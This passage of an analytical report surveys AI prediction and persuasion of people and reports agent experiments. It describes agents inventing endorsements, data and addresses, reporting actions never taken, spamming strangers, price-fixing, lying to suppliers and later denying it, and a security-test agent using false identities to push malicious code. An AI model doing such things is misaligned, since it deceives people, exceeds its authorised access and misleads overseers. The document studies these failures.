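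Mathematicians also learned very little from the paper at first. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Explaining a proof well requires a modest model of people, because an author has to know what readers already understand and where they will get stuck. A science AI without such a model might produce many correct results that people struggle to use.

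The proofs still had a large effect on mathematicians, without the models having to persuade any of them. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations but not that one. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, blamed the bitterness of the Navier–Stokes episode on decisions by the humans involved. That seems right, and withholding knowledge of people from the model would not have changed those decisions.

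It is unclear how far this mathematical ability extends. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. If so, Hubinger's worry that a STEM AI could speed up the development of more dangerous systems applies to current models too. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models might instead solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The difficult parts of planning a wedding mostly involve people, and no program can check whether two sets of relatives will get along.

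### Taking knowledge of people out of a model

If the best science systems learn about people from text, developers might try to remove that knowledge by filtering the training text or editing the trained model. Researchers have had some success with narrower subjects. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of several language models. A good deal of further training designed to teach the models this material failed to do so, and the filtering hardly affected their general abilities. The models could still use such information if someone included it in the prompt.

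Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than dangerous biology. Dangerous biology appears in a small share of documents, whereas nearly every document was written by a person with readers and a purpose in mind. Even mathematics textbooks include warnings about mistakes readers are likely to make. A filter strict enough to remove all knowledge of people would leave very little text.

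Editing a finished model to remove its ability to model people may also damage its other abilities. Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that language models use to work out what other people believe. They reported in 2025 that altering as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters made it much worse at this, and also damaged its general understanding of language. This suggests that the two abilities share some mechanisms, though the researchers were studying how models work out people's beliefs, not trying to build a safe science model. A more careful edit might do less damage. Its effect would also have to last while the model is in use, since a scientist who asks for help with a clinical trial will tell the model about patients again.

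### Keeping the knowledge and dropping the goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. STEM AI restricts intelligence by keeping the system's knowledge narrow. Their own design, Scientist AI, keeps the knowledge that STEM AI leaves out, but it has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities.

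It has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses the theories to work out how likely an answer is. Each theory *T* gets a weight P(*T* | *D*), which is higher if the theory fits the data *D* well and halves for each extra bit needed to write the theory down. The probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* is then the weighted average over all theories:

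P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) P(*T* | *D*).

Suppose another AI proposes a message warning parents that vaccines may run short, and a Scientist AI has to estimate the chance that it causes a panic. Two theories fit past events equally well. The simpler one gives a 1% chance and the other gives 40%. The second theory is one bit longer, so it gets half the weight of the first. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the average is about 14%. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate 1%. If the operators block any message with more than a 5% chance of causing a panic, they would block this one only if they used the average.

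Bengio and colleagues hope to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for more dangerous systems. A guardrail needs a lot of information about people, because most of the harms it should prevent happen to them. The system also has to model people to learn from text at all. If someone writes that a vaccine is dangerous, a model that imitates text learns that people write such things. A Scientist AI is supposed to treat the vaccine's safety and the writer's reasons as two separate unknowns and estimate both.

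The design also tries to prevent forecasts from influencing what they predict. Developers can ask for the probability of an event in an imaginary world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. In the earlier vaccination example, suppose coverage would be 75% if nobody published a forecast. The system would answer 75%, but if officials published that figure, worried parents would raise coverage to 92.5%. The method removes the system's reason to choose a forecast for its effect, but a published forecast can still change what people do and turn out badly wrong as a result.

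*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a comparison of safety methods, calls this an architectural bet, because it relies on AI's growing ability going into explanation and prediction instead of action. Critics have questioned whether prediction and action are so clearly separate. Bengio and colleagues say that a chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning, and that an ordinary classifier has none. But a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move each turn. Similarly, a health ministry could ask which of a hundred messages would persuade the most parents, send that message, report what happened and ask again. The AI would only answer questions, but the ministry would have a very effective system for influencing people.

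Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, or use it to write propaganda and predict how voters will respond. They propose using a second copy to block harmful requests, along with security measures and laws. Even so, training an AI for accuracy avoids a danger of training it for results in the world, which teaches it to produce whatever output gets those results, even by means its users would object to. Careless users can bring back some of that danger. Goals may also make a system more capable for a given amount of computing power. If so, a Scientist AI would have to be larger to match an agent, and nobody knows how that would affect its safety.

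There is still little practical evidence for the proposal. When Bengio and colleagues published it in February 2025, researchers had tried its methods for weighing theories only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading language models. The short-term plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and the long-term plan was to train a new kind of system from scratch. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to carry out this work. Its initial funding was about $30 million, a small fraction of what a leading AI company spends in a year.

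## How well AI systems can predict and persuade people

Proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people assume that it would otherwise understand them well. In an interview included in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, also expects AI to understand people well. She thinks a basic grasp of human psychology is no harder to acquire than physics or programming. For example, she expects a household robot that finds no ham in the fridge to predict that the family wouldn't want it to cook the cat. Nearly everyone would object to that, whereas a planner that has to end measles or keep a carbon price in place must predict things on which people differ. Current systems are much better at some of these predictions than others.

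### Simulating individuals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to respond as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

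The main measure of accuracy is how often a simulation picks the same answer as the real person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later and found that participants gave the same answer as before 79.5% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy as a share of 79.5% | Progress from the commonest answer to 79.5% |
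| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

An early version of the study reported 85% on the measure in the third column, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites that figure. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so 85% is further from a copy of the person than it sounds. The last column is more informative because it shows that an interview gets the simulation halfway from that crude guess to people's own consistency, while demographic details add almost nothing.

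The simulations were worse at predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, participants made decisions such as how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people kept too closely to the choices that earned them the most. This weakness matters for planning, which usually depends more on predicting what people will do than what they will say.

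Simulations can also fail on new tasks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a dataset of over 2,000 people whose simulated versions had matched 72% of their answers to questions withheld for testing. That is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. When researchers invited the same people to new studies, the simulations "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses".

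A model can have a low average error by predicting values close to the average, without using any information about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models did this when they estimated people's personality traits from their writing. Park and colleagues found something similar in simulations based on demographic details, which agreed with the real person 61% of the time but with a simulation that had no information about anyone 75% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64% of the time. A planner can therefore model someone's opinions fairly well, but probably only if that person has spent a couple of hours explaining them.

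### Predicting how lives turn out

Plans that take years also depend on what happens to people in the meantime. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, such as school grades and whether the household was in hardship. They had thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the errors depended heavily on which family was being predicted and very little on the team's method.

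The challenge scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. The typical error shrinks to √(1 − R²) of what guessing the average would give, so even a score of 0.19 reduces it by only 10%.

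Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that persist or change slowly, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Elaborate models typically had an R² 0.01 higher than a regression on a single variable.

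*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes results like these partly to the long gap between the data and the outcome. A record that ends at age 9 can't include a divorce or an inspiring teacher at age 12. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many such predictions to fail even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

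Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and left open how much newer ones would help. One newer approach, used in *LifeSentence* (2026), is to write people's histories as text and train a language model on them. So far there is little sign of a large improvement. In *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), a language model trained on life stories compiled from government registers scored 0.57, while a conventional model using about 100 hand-picked variables scored 0.59. The language model was a small one from 2024, so a stronger one might do better.

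Asking people better questions may improve predictions more than building better models. Cantrell and colleagues cite evidence that a small survey predicted births better than a much larger government register, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

Most large plans don't need to predict what particular people will do. If each of *N* parents independently refuses a vaccine with probability *p*, the share who refuse will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With *p* = 8% and 10,000 parents, this is 0.3 percentage points, so a planner who knows *p* can order about the right number of doses without knowing who will refuse. The calculation fails if parents influence each other. If a rumour reaches all of them, it changes *p*, and the resulting error doesn't shrink as *N* grows.

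### Predicting populations and experiments

Language models can already predict population averages fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans answer survey questions, without interviewing anyone. On new questions from surveys like those it was trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones. Assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole gave an error of 5.6%, so information about the groups improved the predictions only modestly.

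A planner also has to predict how people will respond to something new. Researchers can test whether a model can do this by asking it to forecast the results of experiments in which, for example, one group receives a message or a payment and another doesn't. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects in 70 American survey experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are often the issues in dispute when people resist a plan. These field experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

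Models are better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, though five is a very small sample. Simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those based on demographic details by 8.2.

Errors of this size could easily lead to a bad plan. Suppose a reminder raises vaccination by 1 percentage point and a home visit raises it by 3. If the planner knows the effect of home visits from a trial but relies on a simulation for reminders, it may expect 5 points from reminders and choose them.

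Training on experimental data may reduce such errors. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two small language models trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On new studies, the models reproduced the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o. But reproducing a distribution is different from estimating what would change it. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point, and Lucas made much the same objection to economic models that fitted past data well.

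### Forecasting events and institutions

AI has recently improved fastest at forecasting public events, such as elections, court rulings and new regulations. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had matched *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

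These systems are mostly ordinary language models with extra software that makes them research a question from several angles. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the firms involved, credits their success mainly to speed. An AI can do a week of human research in half an hour, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. It also cautions that tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one startup already supplies a large American company with forecasts of regulatory developments in its sector.

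A planner deciding how to get a law passed or a drug approved could use these forecasts. But the questions in a seasonal tournament resolve within months, while a climate plan needs forecasts that reach decades ahead. The planner also needs to compare what would happen under each of its options. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters.

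Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose officials run vaccination campaigns only in bad years, when a campaign raises coverage from 85% to 88%, and coverage in good years is 95%. The correct forecast is 88% with a campaign and 95% without one, so a planner that picked the option with the better forecast would never run a campaign. The planner needs to know what effect a campaign has on coverage, which forecasting tournaments don't test.

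AI forecasts for some goals include human behaviour as an obstacle. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI puts the chance of halving American respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%. Most of its reasons concern biology, money and time, but it also calls adoption a wildcard because people may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness.

### AI against expert persuaders

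The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the statement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

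The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
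| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The last row of the table shows the debaters' results after they returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

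The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how much it persuaded people, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

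The AI could respond to what each person wrote, but its persuasive advantage over humans apparently didn't depend on understanding people better. A system that is mediocre at predicting people might therefore still be very good at persuading them. If developers reward it only for changing minds, these results give no reason to expect it to be accurate, and it could easily end up manipulating people.

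The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The firm had raised money for the charity for years, though its canvassers may be better face to face than in text. People might also behave differently with larger sums.

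### Does persuasion last, and can it reach enough people?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

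The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that AI will change mass opinion much. In another of the interviews that Wiblin and Rodriguez include, he argues that the internet already has more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so attention is the scarce resource. Paying someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting many people to read it costs far more. He also argues that lasting changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage, came from years of public argument and from conversations with friends, relatives and colleagues.

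Mercier accepts that personalised arguments could be more persuasive, but thinks people have too little time to listen to them. Personalisation also has a drawback, because people often pass on what has convinced them, and an argument tailored to one person may not convince that person's friends.

The experiments support much of this. If one adult in twenty had a 14-minute conversation like those in the study, the shift in average opinion across the population would be about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. The real effect could be smaller, because the study paid people to take part, and those who would never volunteer for such a conversation may be harder to persuade.

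Mercier's argument about attention is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to shift their opinions wouldn't have to buy their attention. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. Mercier said he knew little about language models, and he gave the interview before these experiments.

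How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the plan. If a parent books a vaccination the same day they are persuaded, the effect has lasted long enough. But a carbon price needs voters to support or at least tolerate it through several elections, so a system that relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading them.

### Can correction replace prediction?

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some things will remain unpredictable however intelligent AI becomes. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a thousand is useless after about ten days, and an instrument a thousand times as precise would add only another ten. This is why weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than historical averages. The averages often remain predictable,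 but in some chaotic systems they change unpredictably too.

It is less certain whether this applies to human behaviour. The essay says that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but leaves open whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, even a superintelligent AI might be unable to predict how someone will react to what it says, which would make it harder to control that person precisely over the long term.

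Several commenters on the essay replied that planners don't need to predict so far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without calculating its whole path. Similarly, people deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A planner could choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, and correct them often when things go wrong.

Regular correction can greatly reduce a planner's error. Suppose a district's vaccination coverage drifts up or down at random by about 2 percentage points a year. A planner that sets a policy once will typically be off by 2 × √25 = 10 points after 25 years. One that measures coverage every year and corrects the drift will be off by about 2, without forecasting more than a year ahead. Greece's daily border tests worked in a similar way. But the planner has to intervene 25 times, and people have to accept each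 intervention.

A planner can correct a mistake only if it notices the mistake in time and can still undo it. Falling vaccination coverage meets both conditions reasonably well, but a nuclear exchange meets neither, so a plan to prevent war still needs good predictions of how leaders will behave in a crisis.

Other people can make corrections too. One commenter pointed out that people who get quicker feedback can undo a planner's work even if they are much less intelligent than the planner. For example, a party that opposes a carbon price can watch the campaign for it and respond each week.

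Commenters also noted that the planner has to stay in contact with the people it influences, because a chaotic system soon drifts off course once the steering stops. One suggested that if human minds work this way, a nature retreat might be enough to free someone from an AI's influence. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments are consistent with this, though forgetting would explain them just as well. A planner that relies on making corrections therefore has an incentive to keep its access to people and to control any decision that might end it.

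## What AI agents do when given goals that run through people

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI to change people's minds. A system planning to end a disease would have a broader goal and might not be told to approach anyone. Since 2025, several groups have given AI *agents* broader goals like this and observed how the agents behaved. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by sending emails or placing orders, and that repeatedly prompts it for its next action.

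An agent that tries to influence people may do so for any of three reasons:

- *The task required it.* Nobody can raise money for a charity unless somebody donates.
- *It was a convenient shortcut.* The agent could have made progress in other ways, but influencing people was quicker or paid better.
- *It copied a human habit.* Language models learn from text in which people haggle, plead and send thank-you notes, and they may do the same whether or not it helps.

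An AI agent can have more than one reason for what it writes in a single email. An agent running a shop has to write to its suppliers, but if it lies to them, the lie is a shortcut or a habit. It matters which, because an instruction may be enough to break a habit, while an agent that benefits from one shortcut has a reason to look for others.

### Raising money for charity

Sage, an American non-profit, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and they share a group chat. The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

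The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents raised $1,984 in 30 days, most of it for Helen Keller International, according to the organisers' account, Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page, posted on Twitter, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a good reputation on Reddit so it could post appeals there later, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

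The agents had to influence people to reach this goal, so they had a control incentive, as defined earlier, over donors' decisions. We therefore can't tell from this case whether they would have approached anyone if they had had another way to get the money. The case does provide some evidence of how well they understood their donors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made sensible use of general knowledge about people when it drafted a thank-you email because thanking donors is known to bring in further donations, but it then made up the recipient's address.

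In April 2026 the organisers gave newer agents the same goal, but the agents raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations came from people following the experiment. In 2025 those people could also talk to the agents and help them in the group chat, which was closed to humans in 2026.

The newer agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. They had spent the previous week on social networks for agents and stayed there. On one blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. This behavior looks like a habit that the agents picked up the week before, not from human text. Neither the task nor a search for shortcuts explains it well.

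### Reducing global poverty

In October 2025 the organisers told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes what followed, but a Claude model wrote the summary and it may contain mistakes. The agents built a web page that helps people check which welfare benefits they qualify for. They tried to advertise it on Reddit, which blocked them, and then emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations. The only substantive answer came from the charity Heifer International, which declined.

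AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what the agents did with this refusal. Heifer had written that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite reply showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that they now had "social proof". In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer was "deploying globally". Some follow-ups also pressed recipients with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. The error remains in the AI-written summary, which describes Heifer as having at least reviewed the tool.

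The agents' next goal was to create a popular puzzle game. They wrote to games journalists with made-up player numbers and testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two goals, and most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

An agent with only a computer can hardly reduce poverty unless somebody uses what it makes, so the task required some contact with people, but it didn't require the false claims. These all flattered the product, which is consistent with an agent looking for a shortcut, but also with one writing marketing emails the way they are usually written, out of habit. The invented addresses are stronger evidence of habit, because an email that nobody receives can't persuade anyone. The organisers also found no stated intention to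 deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning about these emails. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and the claim of social proof in its notes and apparently never compared them. Habit, together with some careless reasoning, probably explains most of what happened.

Deliberate fabrication did occur elsewhere in the Village. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports a search through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. In 64 cases, or about one in 1,700 summaries, an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting an action it had never taken. The true number could well be higher, since an agent's written reasoning may omit part of what drives its behaviour, and a summary omits more.

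Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same poverty goal and wrote seven polite, truthful emails. Seven may be too few to tell whether its training had given it better habits, because the Claude agents' emails about the game mostly started out accurate and drifted from the truth after five or ten messages.

### Unwanted kindness

Just before Christmas 2025, the organisers asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and others who had never heard of them. By Christmas Day the agents had tallied 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

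One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, replied "Stop." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's public records to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address and written to him. The agent checked that each message had appeared in its "Sent" folder, then recorded the act as complete. GPT-5.2 told a teaching charity in an email that no reply was needed, although the act couldn't count without one.

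The evidence against a shortcut is fairly strong here, because the emails did so little for the goal as the organisers had defined it. The agents copied the form of a human courtesy and counted how often they had performed it. They knew enough about how strangers feel about unsolicited email to see the problem, but didn't use that knowledge until people complained. GPT-5.1 then wrote that kindness without the option to refuse is "just pressure with a smile", and the agents started building a website where people could ask for help.

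Willison mainly criticised the organisers for letting agents email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that agents need email accounts to be tested on real tasks, but that the team should probably have acted during the poverty goal. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and later also to stop commenting on strangers' software projects. By the 2026 fundraiser, agents had a tool for requesting approval before contacting a stranger.

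The agents did better when people came to them. Early in 2026 they tried to get two city parks cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers, while 13 people volunteered after finding the project online. One volunteer said they had been drawn in by the agents' article on why parks stay dirty. Another, unprompted, recruited friends and cleaned a park in Philadelphia. The agents had published an address three miles from the right park and corrected it only the day before their last working day.

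KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands, which have to sell their work to earn tokens and go dormant if they run out. In August and September 2026, a fault apparently led many of them to conclude that they were about to run out, and they emailed researchers and journalists to plead for jobs. Some claimed that they might die soon without help. The platform's rules made finding customers part of the task, but it is less clear why the agents pleaded. They may have been imitating what a desperate person would write, or they may have pleaded because it might persuade someone to hire them.

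A marketing agent called ColonistOne was asked by its owner to promote a social network. Between June and September 2026 it sent 2,150 emails, mostly to ask academics and journalists whether it had discovered something new. It had little need to question ecologists and philosophers about their fields to promote the network. About 60 researchers replied, some angrily, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*.

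### Running a shop

A shop can't make a profit without suppliers and customers, but its owner can choose how honestly to deal with them. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay each other.

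Andon Labs, which created the test, has published results for a series of Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and it got a 40% discount, according to Claude World. The model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it got its rivals to fix prices. Futurism adds that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

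Three reports show that later models didn't improve steadily: Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, its later post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Reported treatment of suppliers, customers and rivals |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Price-fixing, lies about refunds, and control of a rival's supplies to dictate its prices |
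| Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing only, and less often |
| Fable 5 | Price-fixing, a false claim to a supplier about a cheaper quote, and a plan to make a rival dependent on it |
| Opus 5 | Invented bids from suppliers, broken agreements with rivals, and ignored complaints that called for refunds |

Opus 5 also set a record average final balance of $11,182. TechFeed explains that it did so in the version without rivals, where it had nobody to make agreements with, although some news reports credit the record to broken agreements. Against rivals in the Arena, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly $7,400. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut it, while Opus 5 broke 11 agreements.

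Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but this doesn't establish that dishonesty raises earnings, because Andon Labs found another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and may have lost track of useful information.

These results support the shortcut explanation better than anything in the Village does. The 40% discount shows that a lie could lower a price, and Opus 4.6 wrote down that withholding refunds had saved it hundreds of dollars. Still, pretending to have a better offer elsewhere is an old haggling trick that must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so they may have been copying it. Testing agents with suppliers whose prices never change in response to such claims could help separate the two explanations.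 An agent looking for shortcuts should gradually stop making the claims, while one copying human hagglers would probably continue.

The simulation is also weak evidence about how agents would treat real people. Retail Systems reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they may have treated it as a game that allows bluffing, as *Diplomacy* does.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025 and lost money. Customers usually got the better of it, and employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It agreed that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for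 a pack of soft drinks worth about $15.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree to requests. If so, this habit also came from training, but not from copying shopkeepers. The agent did seem to be copying people when it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which could not have increased its profits. Later in 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped the losses, but people could still talk them into bad decisions.

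The apparent shift in agents from pushovers to ruthless within about a year rests on an unreliable comparison. The office shop had real customers who enjoyed testing the agent's limits, while the ruthless behaviour appeared in simulations. Nobody has shown that Opus 5 could exploit a group of Anthropic employees.

### A false identity in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents had targeted real people while being tested on their hacking skills. AISI ran seven models on two fictional challenges, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

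In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI knows of no resulting harm. The Decoder reports that AISI considers this the first time such risks have appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

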